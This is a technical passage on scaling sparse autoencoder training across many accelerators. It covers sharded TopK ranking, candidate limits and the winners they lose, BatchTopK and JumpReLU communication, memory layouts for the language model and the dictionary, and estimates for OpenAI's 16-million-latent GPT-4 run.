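With k = 64 and eight shards, there are 512 candidates per token, or 1,024 numbers including the indices. Adding up reconstructions of width 3,584 takes about as long as gathering 7,168 numbers, since an all-reduce is half as fast as an all-gather. The ranking therefore adds about 14% to the communication time. But the time for the ranking grows with the number of shards, while the time for the reconstruction hardly does. The two are equal at p = d/k, or 56 shards in this example. With 512 shards, the ranking would take nine times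 as long as the reconstruction exchange, and for OpenAI's usual batch of 131,072 tokens each accelerator would receive 34 GB of candidates per step.

The accelerators can halve this traffic by leaving out the indices. Gao and colleagues note that TopK without an encoder bias is equivalent to a JumpReLU whose threshold changes with each token so that exactly k latents pass. That threshold is the kth largest candidate value. Once an accelerator has the threshold, it can keep its own latents that reach it, although a tie may add an extra latent. A decoder split by coordinate still needs the indices, because each accelerator decodes selected latents from every shard.

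OpenMOSS's *Models*, the reference for the SAE classes in its library, describes an option that multiplies each pre-activation by the length of the latent's decoder column before ranking. This prevents a longer decoder column from lowering the latent's measured activation. Because the library splits both matrices by latent, each accelerator holds complete columns and can compute their lengths without communication. The reference also mentions schedules that lower k during training. The number of candidates is proportional to k, so the accelerators exchange the most candidates at the start of such a run.

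PyTorch has a distributed tensor type that handles many exchanges automatically, but OpenMOSS says that some cases still require converting these tensors to local ones and handling them manually. Ranking across shards is therefore worth checking, since a general-purpose routine that gathered the whole table first would give the right answer but lose most of the benefit of splitting the latents.

### OpenAI's limit on candidates

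The exact method discards most candidates. With 512 shards and k = 64, the accelerators exchange 32,768 candidates to find 64 winners. To reduce this communication, Gao and colleagues "truncate to a capacity factor of 2 per shard". They don't give a formula, but this most naturally means that each shard may send twice its equal share of the winners. With p shards, an equal share is k/p, so each shard sends about 2k/p candidates per token, and all shards together send 2k, regardless of p. For k = 64, that is 128 candidates.

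The limit has no effect with one or two shards, because 2k/p is then at least k. With more shards, it can exclude one of the top k latents. For example, with a capacity factor of 1, each of the toy SAE's two accelerators may submit only one candidate. For x = (2.0, 1.8, 0, 0), the largest pre-activations are 2.0 for latent 2, 1.8 for latent 4 and 1.08 for latent 7. Exact TopK with k = 2 keeps latents 2 and 4 and reconstructs x perfectly. But both are on accelerator A, which submits only latent 2, so latent 7 from accelerator B is selected instead of latent 4. The reconstruction becomes (2.0, 0.648, 0.864, 0), with a squared error of 2.07.

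The token still has k active latents, so a count of active latents would not reveal the problem. Latent 4 gets no gradient from this token, and latent 7 gets one it would not have received under exact TopK. The SAE's output also depends on how the latents are divided, so the same weights can give a different reconstruction on 8 accelerators than on 512, or when someone later runs the finished SAE with exact TopK.

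Losing a top-k latent usually does less damage than in this example. Each shard sends its largest values, so it leaves out only the smallest of its top-k latents, and the latents that replace them rank just below the top k.

### How many winners the limit excludes

Gao and colleagues report no measurement of this loss, so the following figures are a calculation. Suppose that each of a token's k winners is equally likely to be on any shard. The number X on a given shard then follows a binomial distribution with k trials and probability 1/p. If each shard may submit c candidates, the expected number of lost winners per token is

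$$p\;\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,X-c)\big] = p\sum_{j=c+1}^{k}(j-c)\binom{k}{j}\Big(\frac{1}{p}\Big)^{j}\Big(1-\frac{1}{p}\Big)^{k-j}$$

The exact distribution is hypergeometric because every shard holds exactly n/p latents, but with a million latents and k = 64 the difference is negligible.

With eight shards, each shard has 8 winners on average and the limit is 16, which is about three standard deviations above the average. A given shard exceeds the limit on 0.18% of tokens. With 64 shards, the average is 1 and the limit is 2, and about five shards exceed the limit on a typical token.

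| Shards | Fair share k/p | Limit per shard | Candidates per token | Winners lost, of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 16 | 128 | 0.02 |
| 16 | 4 | 8 | 128 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 2 | 4 | 128 | 2.2 |
| 64 | 1 | 2 | 128 | 6.4 |
| 128 | 0.5 | 1 | 128 | 13.5 |
| 256 | 0.25 | 1 (rounded up from 0.5) | 256 | 7.3 |
| 512 | 0.125 | 1 (rounded up from 0.25) | 512 | 3.8 |

The number of top-k latents lost depends mainly on the average number per shard. A limit of twice the average leaves plenty of room for chance variation when the average is several, but not when it is one or less.

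*A Faster Generalized Two-Stage Approximate Top-K* (Samaga, Yerram and colleagues, 2025) provides a check on these figures. It describes an algorithm for ranking within a single chip that divides an array into buckets, takes the largest few values from each, and ranks only those. Buckets correspond to shards here, and the paper derives the same formula for lost winners. In tests with a capacity factor of 2, the algorithm searched for the top 1,024 of 262,144 numbers. It found 99.9% of them with 128 buckets and 16 values from each (a fair share of 8), and 96.3% with 512 buckets and 4 values from each (a fair share of 2). The table's corresponding rows, for 8 and 32 shards, imply 99.97% and 96.5%.

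When a shard's fair share, k/p, is below one half, the limit of 2k/p is less than 1 and has to be rounded. Rounding down to zero would leave no candidates. Rounding up to one gives as many candidates as there are shards. This makes the effective capacity factor larger than 2, which is why the loss falls again after 128 shards. OpenAI split its largest SAE 512 ways, so rounding would have mattered unless k was at least 256. The paper doesn't describe how the code handled it.

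A rough gauge of what a 10% loss costs comes from the scaling law that Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 SAEs, which gives the reconstruction error L as a function of n and k:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50+0.26\ln k-0.017\ln n-0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32-0.085\ln k}$$

For a million latents, reducing k from 64 to 57.6 raises the predicted error by about 2%. That probably overstates the effect, since the latents lost from the top k are weakly active and others replace them. But a latent that usually activates weakly could lose much more than 10% of its activations.

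A higher limit would lose fewer winners and still need far fewer candidates than the exact method. With 64 shards, a capacity factor of 4 would reduce the loss from 6.4 winners to 0.25. It would double the number of candidates to 256, while the exact method uses 4,096. With 512 shards, submitting two candidates per shard would reduce the loss from 3.8 winners to 0.15.

Accelerators can also find the exact top k without gathering every candidate. Two accelerators merge their lists of k candidates and keep the k largest, then each merges the result with another accelerator that has done the same. After nine such rounds, 512 accelerators all have the exact top k, and each has received 9 × 64 = 576 candidates per token, close to the 512 in the last row of the table. However, this method has nine start-up delays instead of one. Gao and colleagues say that further savings on their all-gather were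 possible but would have required modifying NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library. They don't name those savings. This kind of merge may have been one, because NCCL's built-in reductions cover sums and maximums but not top-k lists.

### Winners that share a shard

The calculation assumes that winners fall on shards independently. If a token's 64 winners instead come in 32 pairs, the two members of a pair might always be on the same shard. With eight shards, the expected number of winners lost per token would then rise from 0.02 to 0.32, because each pair takes up two places on its shard.

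OpenAI's initialization makes such clustering unlikely because the latents start with random directions, which gives related latents no tendency to end up on the same shard. The limit might even push them apart, because some latents on crowded shards receive no gradient. Clustering would be more likely if someone built a wide dictionary by copying each latent of a narrower one several times and storing the copies next to each other.

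Randomly shuffling the latents before splitting them solves most of this problem. The order of latents doesn't affect what an exact SAE computes, and averaged over all possible shuffles, the expected loss for any token equals the hypergeometric figure. Samaga and colleagues list the assumption of random placement as a limitation of their analysis, because they would have to rearrange every new input, but an SAE's latents need to be shuffled only once, at the start. A few related latents will still land on the same shard by chance and stay there, so the same latents will be dropped whenever that group is active.

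### Ranking within each accelerator

Even before accelerators communicate, finding the k largest values can take longer than computing all the values. Accelerators do most of their arithmetic in units built for matrix multiplication, which ranking can't use. Samaga and colleagues timed an exact search for the top 2% of hidden activations in Gemma 2 9B's feed-forward blocks. On a TPU v5e, the search took 27 times as long as the matrix multiplication that produced the activations, and on an NVIDIA A100 it took 4.8 times as long.

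Another of their tests, which resembles an SAE encoder, multiplied 1,024 vectors by a million others and found the top 1,024 results for each. The multiplication took 7 milliseconds on a TPU v5e and the exact ranking took 587. These vectors had only 128 entries. With Gemma's width of 3,584, the multiplication would take about 40 milliseconds at the chip's peak speed, so exact ranking would still take roughly 15 times as long. Splitting the latents also speeds up ranking, because each accelerator ranks only its own share.

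The two-stage method replaces most of that work. An earlier version, by Chern and colleagues, took only the largest value from each bucket and is available in JAX, Google's numerical computing library. Taking several values from each of fewer buckets finds the same share of the top k values with a shorter list to sort. To find 95% of them in the 262,144-number test, the method needed a list of 16,384 values when it took one per bucket and 2,048 when it took four. In the million-vector test, taking four per bucket cut the whole operation to 10 milliseconds while finding 99% of the top k values.

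Part of that speed came from running the first stage inside the multiplication. As each result is computed, the chip compares it with the best few in its bucket and discards it if it is too small. Keeping m values per bucket takes 5m − 2 operations per result, or 18 for m = 4. With vectors of 128 entries, a TPU v5e has time for about 8 such operations per result during the multiplication. At Gemma's width it has time for 28 times as many, so an SAE encoder would leave plenty of time for the comparisons.

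For SAE training, the larger benefit could be saving memory. A chip that discards pre-activations as it computes them doesn't have to store the B by n table, which takes 17 GB for a million latents and 4,096 tokens. With k = 64, keeping four candidates in each of 128 buckets would take 17 MB instead and, by the formula above, miss only 0.02 of the top-k latents per token. TopK's backward pass doesn't need the discarded values. Samaga's group tested language models and vector search but not SAEs. To support OpenAI's recipe, the code would also have to handle ranking the pre-activations twice.

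### A second ranking for dead latents

To revive dead latents, OpenAI's recipe selects, for each token, the k_aux dead latents with the largest pre-activations and uses them to compute a reconstruction ê of the error e = x − x̂. The full loss is

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert e-\hat{e}\rVert^2$$

where α is typically 1/32. Because both rankings use the same pre-activations, Gao and colleagues put the extra computation at only about 10%. Code that discarded pre-activations during the multiplication would need to keep a second set of candidates, taken from the dead latents only.

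The second ranking works like the first but can involve far more candidates. Gao et al. set k_aux to a power of two close to d/2, which is 2,048 at Gemma's width. On eight shards, the exact method would then gather 16,384 candidates per token, 32 times as many as the main ranking with k = 64. Gathering these candidates and their indices would take more than four times as long as summing the main reconstructions.

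A capacity factor of 2 is much safer here because the fair share is larger. With eight shards, the fair share is 256, so the limit would almost never exclude anything. With 512 shards, it is 4, and the limit would still exclude less than 1% of the selected latents. Missing a few dead latents also matters less than missing winners, because any reasonable selection gives dead latents some gradient, which is the purpose.

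The accelerators could therefore skip the ranking exchange and let each shard choose k_aux/p of its own dead latents. If 7% of the latents are dead, as at the end of OpenAI's largest run, each of 512 shards has roughly 2,300 dead latents on average, far more than the four it would need to choose. A shard with unusually few dead latents would train those more often. The accelerators would still have to sum their partial reconstructions.

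The code also has to keep a record of which latents are dead. With one copy of the dictionary, each accelerator can do this for its own latents. If several copies process different tokens, a latent that is inactive in one may be active in another, so accelerators holding the same shard must combine their records. A latent that the candidate limit repeatedly excludes from the main ranking will be recorded as inactive, even though an exact ranking would have selected it.

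### One cutoff for a whole batch

BatchTopK ranks activations across the whole batch, so a token can have more or fewer than k active latents. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that BatchTopK outperformed TopK on Gemma 2 2B at several values of k. Decode Research calls the method state of the art in its guide to SAELens, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it for all its SAEs.

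TopK compares latents only within a token, so each copy of the dictionary can rank its own tokens separately. BatchTopK compares latents across all tokens in the batch, so its ranking has to include every accelerator in the grid. An exact all-gather would be wasteful because any one accelerator could hold all Bk winners, so each would have to send Bk candidates. With B = 4,096 tokens and k = 64, that is 262,144 candidates per accelerator.

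The accelerators need to agree on only one number, the smallest pre-activation to keep. A 16-bit format has at most 32,768 different non-negative values, so each accelerator can count how many of its pre-activations have each value. An all-reduce then sums these counts, which take 131 kB. Every accelerator adds the totals from the largest value downward until it reaches Bk, the number of entries to keep, and the value where it stops is the cutoff. Many entries may tie at the cutoff, so the average number of active latents can be slightly above k. With 32-bit numbers, the accelerators would do this for the first 16 bits, then repeat it for the remaining 16 bits of the entries in the cutoff group.

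A candidate limit is a worse fit for BatchTopK because some latents are active very often. Pooling the tokens keeps chance variation small, at only about 0.5% of the fair share of 32,768 winners per batch on eight shards, but it doesn't spread a common latent's activations across shards. Gao and colleagues found a latent in their GPT-2 small SAEs that was active on about 40% of tokens. A latent that common would produce about 1,640 activations in a batch. On 512 shards, the fair share is 512 winners per batch and a factor of 2 allows 1,024, so the latent's shard would lose more than a third of those activations.

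BatchTopK needs to compare tokens only during training. Afterwards, it uses a fixed threshold, which the 2024 paper estimates by averaging each batch's smallest positive activation over many batches. Each accelerator can then apply the threshold to its own latents without communicating with the others.

### Rules that need no ranking

From the start of training, ReLU and JumpReLU select each latent by comparing its own pre-activation with a threshold, so selection takes no communication between shards. Some JumpReLU penalties still require counting each token's active latents across all shards.

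JumpReLU's separate thresholds may also select better latents than a shared cutoff, which can be too low for some latents and too high for others. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) compared JumpReLU with BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B and found that JumpReLU's thresholds were much lower on average and varied more between latents as the number of active latents grew. The paper suggests that this is one reason JumpReLU copes better when too many latents are active.

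The disadvantage of JumpReLU is that the number of active latents is unpredictable. With TopK, the code can reserve exactly k places per token in the sparse lists that the decoder uses, but JumpReLU needs room for more, especially early in training. OpenMOSS therefore uses its sparse decoder routine only once at least 99.6% of an activation table's entries are zero. With a million latents, a token can still have about 4,200 active latents at that threshold, 66 times as many as with k = 64.

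## Sharing accelerators between the language model and the dictionary

The memory counts so far mostly exclude the language model that produces the activations. A trainer that generates activations as it goes must hold both that model and the dictionary in memory. Gemma 2 9B adds 18.5 GB of weights.

The language model and the dictionary also suit different layouts. A language model that fits on one accelerator is easiest to run as one copy per accelerator, each processing its own documents, because the copies never need to exchange data. Each accelerator then has activations for only its own tokens. But if the dictionary's latents are split across accelerators, every accelerator needs the activations for all the tokens, because any token may activate any latent.

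In a blog post, ezyang (2025) calls a strategy "multiplexed" if it reuses another strategy's dimension of the mesh, or grid of accelerators. Here the same eight GPUs can hold eight copies of the language model and eight shards of the dictionary, as long as the activations change layout between the two.

### Moving a batch from copies to shards

Take Llama 3.1 8B, whose activations are 4,096 numbers wide, on eight GPUs with an illustrative batch of 4,096 tokens:

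1. Each GPU runs its own copy of the language model on its own documents and puts the activations in a buffer.
2. Each GPU draws 512 activations at random from its buffer. In 16 bits, they take 4.2 MB.
3. An all-gather gives every GPU the other seven sets, so all eight have the same batch of 34 MB.
4. Each GPU encodes the whole batch with its own latents, and the accelerators rank and sum their results as before.

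Each GPU receives 29 MB in the third step. With p shards, the general amount is

$$\frac{p-1}{p}\,Bd$$

numbers, which barely changes as p grows. Since an all-gather takes half as long as an all-reduce of the same size, this step adds about 50% to the time for summing the reconstructions. Over links that carry 100 GB per second, it takes 0.3 milliseconds.

This exchange is far faster than running the language model on the whole batch on every GPU. Llama's 32 layers have about 7 billion parameters and require about 14 billion operations per token, which take 45 microseconds at the peak speed of an NVIDIA A100. Receiving a finished activation takes 0.08 microseconds.

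Standard SAE training sends no gradients back to the language model, but end-to-end training, an experimental option in EleutherAI's trainer, does because its loss depends on the language model's output. If the latents are split across GPUs, each GPU would need the reconstructions for its own tokens, and later every GPU would need the gradients for all tokens. Together these two transfers carry as much data as the usual all-reduce, so the main extra work is the backward pass through the language model's remaining layers.

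### Llama Scope's mixed parallelism

*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of 256 SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, one with 32,768 latents and one with 131,072 at each of four positions in all 32 layers. During training, every GPU holds a copy of the language model and its own activation buffer, while tensor parallelism divides the SAE among the GPUs. The paper calls this arrangement mixed parallelism.

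Generation and training alternate. The language model fills the buffers, the SAE trains on random draws until half the activations have been used, and the language model then refills the buffers. The code reshuffles them at each refill because activations from the same document are highly correlated. Shuffling mixes documents only within each GPU's buffer, but every training batch combines draws from all the buffers. An activation takes about 8 kB, so a buffer of a million activations would take 8.2 GB. The token each activation comes from takes only 2 bytes.

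The group chose this mixture because it found that training SAEs is fast but takes a lot of memory, while generating activations is slower but takes less. The following estimates test that reasoning, assuming dense multiplications, 16 bytes per SAE parameter, and activations from the last layer. The third row is hypothetical.

| Latents | Language model, operations per token | SAE, operations per token | SAE weights, gradients and moments |
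|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 14 billion | 1.6 billion | 4 GB |
| 131,072 | 14 billion | 6.4 billion | 17 GB |
| 1,048,576 | 14 billion | 52 billion | 137 GB |

Generating activations is indeed the slower job at both of Llama Scope's widths, but training the SAE becomes slower above roughly 280,000 latents. The memory argument is weaker. Llama's weights take 16 GB, about as much as the wider SAE and four times as much as the narrower one, although tables of pre-activations add to the SAE's memory use.

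Splitting the wider SAE across eight GPUs would reduce its memory from 17 to 2 GB per GPU, but each GPU would still hold 16 GB of language model. The total per GPU would fall from 33 to 18 GB, and either amount fits on an 80 GB GPU. With a million latents, the same split would reduce the total from 153 to 33 GB. Mixed parallelism is therefore more valuable for dictionaries wider than those in Llama Scope.

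He and colleagues don't report how many GPUs their mixed runs used or how much memory the split saved. They say a single A100 is enough to train SAEs on an 8-billion-parameter model without saving activations in advance. Saving them would have taken about 2 TB of storage and a disk that could deliver at least 500 MB per second. At 8 kB each, 2 TB holds about 240 million activations.

Generating activations during training repeats work when dictionaries that use the same activations are trained separately. Llama Scope has dictionaries of two widths at every position, so training them separately means generating the same activations twice.

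### What OpenMOSS has added since

OpenMOSS, the team behind Llama Scope, maintains the training code as an open library, *Language Model SAEs*. A snapshot with news up to September 2025 lists mixed parallelism as a key component but warns that some parallelism strategies were not working.

The library now has a new name and a 2.0 beta release. According to OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium*, it supports any combination of data, model and "head" parallelism, for both training and analysis. It also supports Huawei's Ascend accelerators and more kinds of dictionary, including cross-layer transcoders.

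OpenMOSS's distributed guide also shows how to generate activations in a separate run, with eight-way data parallelism. A dictionary trained on those saved activations doesn't have to share memory with the language model. The guide gives no memory figures for any of these layouts.

Memory problems can also arise outside the training step, when the dictionary is saved. The library's source code, included in OpenMOSS's reference pages, shows that each accelerator reads only its own slice when loading from the common safetensors format, but that saving in that format first assembles the complete weights on every accelerator. For the million-latent Gemma SAE in 32 bits, this would briefly take 30 GB per accelerator, twice its one-eighth share of the weights, gradients and moments. With 16.8 million latents at the same width, saving this way would take 481 GB per accelerator and fail. The library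 also has a distributed checkpoint format that saves the shards without assembling them.

In another workaround, the library manually averages activations on each accelerator for one of its sparsity penalties, because this lowers memory use in the backward pass. A comment in the code suggests that a bug in PyTorch's distributed tensors probably caused the extra memory use.

### Whole dictionaries on different GPUs

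By default, EleutherAI's trainer copies every SAE to every GPU, which *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders* describes as simple but "very memory inefficient". Its distribute_modules option, called distribute_layers in some older versions and forks, instead gives each GPU the complete SAEs for certain layers.

The documentation's example trains 16 SAEs, one for every even layer of Llama 3 8B. This puts two SAEs on each GPU of an eight-GPU server. The example also uses microbatches and loads the language model in 8-bit precision. Its documented memory use is at most 48 GB per GPU.

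That figure is plausible. EleutherAI's published SAEs for this model are 32 times as wide as its activations, which gives 131,072 latents. If the example uses the same width and 16 bytes per parameter, two SAEs take 34 GB and the 8-bit language model takes 8 GB, leaving 6 GB for everything else. Copying all 16 SAEs to every GPU would take 275 GB on each.

This arrangement also needs less communication than splitting every dictionary. Each GPU receives activations only for its own two layers and can rank latents and compute reconstructions without the other GPUs. If the GPUs split all 16 SAEs by latent, each would need activations from all 16 layers, and the GPUs would have to sum 16 reconstructions. By the ring formula, they would transfer 24 times as much data, not counting the exchange for TopK.

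But assigning whole dictionaries to GPUs doesn't reduce the memory needed for a single wide one, so an SAE that needs 120 GB must have all of it on one GPU. The trainer also requires the number of GPUs to divide the number of layers evenly, so with one layer, this option can use only one GPU.

### Shrinking or moving the language model

Loading the language model in 8 bits halves the memory for its weights. For Gemma 2 9B, this frees about 9 GB per GPU, enough for 80,000 more latents at 115 kB each. If eight GPUs split the dictionary, they can hold about 640,000 more latents in total. However, the SAE then learns from the activations of a slightly altered model, and EleutherAI's documentation gives no measurement of the effect on quality.

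A trainer can also leave out the layers after the one the SAE is trained on. For an SAE at layer 20 of Gemma's 42 layers, this would reduce the language model from 18.5 GB to about 10 GB without changing the activations at that layer.

Splitting the language model across the same GPUs with tensor parallelism would save more memory. It would also make the all-gather unnecessary, because every GPU would have the complete residual stream after each layer's all-reduces. But Gemma's first 20 layers would need 40 all-reduces, which carry 80 times as much data as the all-gather they replace. At 100 GB per second, they would take about 0.02 seconds for 4,096 tokens, as long as the SAE's own multiplications take on eight Hopper GPUs.

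The largest language models have to be split across accelerators. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model that the company ran across eight GPUs. The code captured activations just after the GPUs had combined their results, so it didn't need a separate step to gather them. An SAE split across the same GPUs could have used those activations directly.

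Goodfire instead saved the language model's activations first and trained an SAE on them afterwards. The activations for 3 billion tokens took up about 33 TB after compression. To avoid slowing the language model, the code copied activations to a staging buffer in GPU memory, and separate threads moved them to CPU memory and then to disk. Each eight-GPU server processed 14,000 tokens per second, so ten servers could process all 3 billion in six hours.

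The two jobs could also run at the same time on different GPUs. With a million latents on Gemma 2 9B, the dictionary needs about 45 billion operations per token and the language model's first 20 layers need about 8 billion, so one GPU for the language model and seven for the dictionary would be fairly balanced. A different dictionary width or model layer would change the ratio of operations, whereas GPUs that alternate between the two jobs, as in Llama Scope, stay busy at any ratio.

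The table compares these options for one wide dictionary and for many of moderate width. It lists memory per GPU on an eight-GPU server, counting 16 bytes per SAE parameter and a complete 16-bit language model but not buffers or tables of pre-activations.

| Arrangement | One SAE with 1,048,576 latents on Gemma 2 9B | Sixteen SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy everything | 139 GB | 291 GB |
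| Assign whole dictionaries, copy the model | 139 GB on one GPU | 50 GB |
| Split the latents, copy the model | 34 GB | 50 GB |
| Split the latents and the model | 17 GB | 36 GB |
| Split the latents, run the model elsewhere | 15 GB | 34 GB |

For the wide dictionary, only the arrangements that split the latents fit on 80 GB GPUs. For the sixteen moderately sized ones, assigning whole dictionaries to each GPU takes no more memory than splitting them and needs much less communication.

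### SAELens on several accelerators

SAELens, the library Goodfire used for its million-latent run, documents none of these arrangements. Its training guide, by Decode Research, has a single device setting and describes no way to copy or split an SAE across accelerators. According to the guide, one A100 can typically train a decent SAE within hours. The guide also describes how to save activations first, which frees the memory the language model would occupy during training but can take a very large amount of disk space.

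The recent additions listed in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) include version 6, new SAE types and training on synthetic data, but no features for multiple accelerators.

Researchers can train a wider dictionary elsewhere and then use it in SAELens. OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium* can convert its ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs to the SAELens format after training. Moving a dictionary the other way is harder, because *Llamascopium* can't load SAELens dictionaries directly onto several accelerators.

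## The OpenAI and Anthropic runs

OpenAI's 16-million-latent dictionary and Anthropic's 34-million-latent one are far too large to train on a single accelerator with any of the methods above. Neither company has published the width of its language model's activations, so any memory estimate for these runs is partly based on assumptions.

### What OpenAI reported

Gao and colleagues trained the 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4's residual stream activations from five-sixths of the way through the model, using 40 billion tokens in 64-token contexts. Most of their experiments used batches of 131,072 tokens, and at that size the run would take about 305,000 steps.

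The paper's one-page systems appendix describes a combination of data parallelism and tensor sharding, with 512-way sharding for the largest SAE. The only transfers that the group overlapped with other work were the exchange of encoder gradients and the copying of data from host memory to the GPUs.

According to the appendix, which doesn't define "naive" or break the figure down, a naive implementation can be ten times slower at the largest scales. The sparse kernels account for a factor of six at most. The remaining factor of at least about 1.7 presumably comes from the limit on TopK candidates, the large batches and the fused kernels that reduce memory traffic.

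GPT-4 probably ran on other machines. The list of contributions includes infrastructure for "scraping activations", and the transfers from host memory suggest that the activations came from outside the training GPUs. If OpenAI stored all 40 billion activations, they would take up about 1 PB, assuming a width of 12,288 and 16 bits per number.

The paper doesn't give the GPU model, the number format, GPT-4's width or this run's k. The ICLR 2025 version has the same systems appendix as Gao and colleagues' first version of June 2024 and adds no hardware details. Outsiders can't get the missing values from the weights either, because OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) announced the release of autoencoders for GPT-2 small only. OpenAI released a viewer for the GPT-4 dictionary's features.

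### Memory per GPU

The estimate needs these inputs:

| Quantity | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 16,777,216 | reported as 16 million, exact power of two assumed |
| Tokens per batch | 131,072 | reported for most experiments, assumed for this run |
| Shards of latents | 512 | reported as 512-way sharding, assumed to mean no copies |
| Activation width d | 12,288 | assumed, the width of GPT-3 |
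| Bytes per parameter | 20 | assumed, 16 for training with Adam and 4 for the averaged weights |
| Bytes per pre-activation | 2 | assumed |

With these values the SAE has 412 billion parameters, more than twice as many as GPT-3. The weights, gradients, moments and averaged weights take 20 bytes per parameter, or 8.2 TB in total. Each of 512 GPUs would hold 32,768 latents and 16 GB (15 GiB) of this data.

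The pre-activations of those latents for the full batch add

$$131{,}072 \times 32{,}768 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 8 \text{ GiB}$$

Sharding doesn't shrink the tables that have one d-wide row per token, because every shard needs the whole batch. Each such table takes 3 GiB in 16-bit precision. The code needs at least three of them, for the input, the reconstruction error and the second reconstruction that OpenAI's recipe uses to revive dead latents. These add 9 GiB and bring the total to about 32 GiB per GPU, not counting communication buffers and temporary results.

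The width is the most important unknown. Every 1,024 numbers of width add 1.25 GiB of state per GPU and 0.75 GiB for the three tables, so the total would be 24 GiB at a width of 8,192 and 40 GiB at 16,384. The number format matters less because mixed precision also takes 20 bytes per parameter, including the averaged weights, although 32-bit pre-activations would add another 8 GiB.

Each of these totals would fit easily on an 80 GB GPU. The state would fit on 103 such GPUs, so OpenAI probably used 512 as much for speed as for memory.

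### If the 512 include copies

"512-way sharding" most naturally means that the dictionary was split into 512 different pieces. But according to the same paragraph, the group also used data parallelism, and the overlapped exchange of encoder gradients requires multiple copies of the dictionary. The 512 could therefore be the total across copies, such as four copies with 128 shards each. Or each copy could have 512 shards, which would take more than 512 GPUs.

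A worked example in How To Scale Your Model has the same structure. It splits an array 16 ways and keeps two copies on 32 chips, so each chip holds a sixteenth of the array and all 32 together hold twice its size. Four copies of OpenAI's SAE, each split into 128 shards, would take 33 TB of state in total, instead of 8.2 TB for one copy.

| Layout | GPUs | State | Pre-activations | Three d-wide tables | Total per GPU |
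|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 shards, 1 copy | 512 | 15 GiB | 8 GiB | 9 GiB | 32 GiB |
| 256 shards, 2 copies | 512 | 30 GiB | 8 GiB | 4.5 GiB | 43 GiB |
| 128 shards, 4 copies | 512 | 60 GiB | 8 GiB | 2.3 GiB | 70 GiB |
| 64 shards, 8 copies | 512 | 120 GiB | 8 GiB | 1.1 GiB | 129 GiB |
| 512 shards, 2 copies | 1,024 | 15 GiB | 4 GiB | 4.5 GiB | 24 GiB |

If the GPUs had 80 GB and the assumed width is about right, 512 GPUs could hold at most four copies of the autoencoder. More copies would fit if the optimizer state were split across them, as in ZeRO, but the paper calls its data parallelism "standard" and doesn't mention splitting the state.

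### Why large batches helped

Batches of 131,072 tokens are far larger than the 2,048 or 4,096 that Gao and colleagues describe as typical of earlier work. Larger batches reduce the overhead of parallel training because some of the work in each step doesn't grow with the batch, so it is spread over more tokens.

The next table estimates both kinds for 512 GPUs. The estimates assume NVIDIA A100s at their peak speed, memory bandwidth of 2 TB per second, link bandwidth of 100 GB per second, 16-bit reconstructions and 32-bit gradients.

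| Work per step on each GPU | 4,096 tokens | 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Compute pre-activations | 11 ms | 338 ms |
| Send reconstructions, 512 shards | 2 ms | 64 ms |
| Start-up delays of that exchange | 5 ms | 5 ms |
| Update weights, moments and averages, 512 shards | 14 ms | 14 ms |
| Exchange gradients, if 128 shards and 4 copies | 193 ms | 193 ms |

With small batches, updating the weights would take longer than computing the pre-activations, but with OpenAI's batches it takes about 4% as long. Batch size matters much more when there are several copies of the dictionary, because the GPUs must then exchange gradients. In the layout with four copies, GPUs would spend 18 times as long exchanging gradients as encoding tokens at a batch size of 4,096 tokens, but a little over half as long at 131,072.

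A ring all-reduce across 512 GPUs cuts the array into 512 pieces and passes them along in 1,022 rounds, each with its own start-up delay. At 4,096 tokens, each piece is 0.2 MB and takes 2 microseconds to send, less than the 5 microseconds assumed in the table for starting a transfer. At 131,072 tokens, each piece takes 63 microseconds, so the start-up delay adds little. Communication libraries have other algorithms with fewer rounds, and OpenAI doesn't report which algorithm it used.

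Large batches also mean fewer weight updates for the same number of tokens. On GPT-2 small, OpenAI found that SAEs trained to convergence reached about the same error at different batch sizes, provided the other settings suited the batch. With a fixed amount of compute, however, batch size substantially affected the error. The 16-million-latent run is closer to the fixed-compute case, because OpenAI ran out of compute before the SAE converged. The large batches may therefore have reduced its quality somewhat, but smaller ones would have made the run slower.

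### How far the run got

For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.65. Going from one million latents to 16 million would take about six times as many tokens, and nearly 100 times as much computation because each token also requires 16 times as much. Gao and colleagues expect this trend to break eventually because, if tokens kept growing more slowly than latents, the number of tokens each latent learns from would approach zero.

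The group tracked how well single latents could predict 61 labeled properties of text, such as its language or topic. For the largest SAE, these scores started to improve only after about 10 billion tokens, a quarter of the run. A test run of a few hundred million tokens can therefore confirm that a wide dictionary fits in memory, but it gives little evidence about whether the dictionary will learn anything useful.

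When the finished SAE's reconstructions replaced GPT-4's activations, GPT-4's predictions were about as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. OpenAI suggested that mapping all of a frontier model's concepts may require billions or trillions of features, and said this would be hard even with its own techniques. Under the assumptions above, each latent takes 0.49 MB, so a billion latents would need 492 TB, or the entire memory of more than 6,000 80 GB GPUs. A trillion would need more than six million GPUs.

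### What the missing k would settle

The number of active latents per token, k, hardly affects the memory estimate because the sparse lists are small compared with the dictionary. But k determines how closely the run followed TopK, because a capacity factor of 2 lets each of the 512 shards submit only k/256 candidates per token.

OpenAI's scaling experiments on GPT-4 used k from 32 to 512 with narrower dictionaries, so the largest run plausibly used a k in that range. The table applies the formula for lost winners from the TopK discussion, assuming that winners fall on shards at random and that the code raises limits below one to one.

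| k | Limit with 512 shards | Winners lost | Limit with 128 shards | Winners lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 (from 0.125) | 3% | 1 (from 0.5) | 11% |
| 64 | 1 (from 0.25) | 6% | 1 | 21% |
| 128 | 1 (from 0.5) | 11% | 2 | 10% |
| 256 | 1 | 21% | 4 | 4% |
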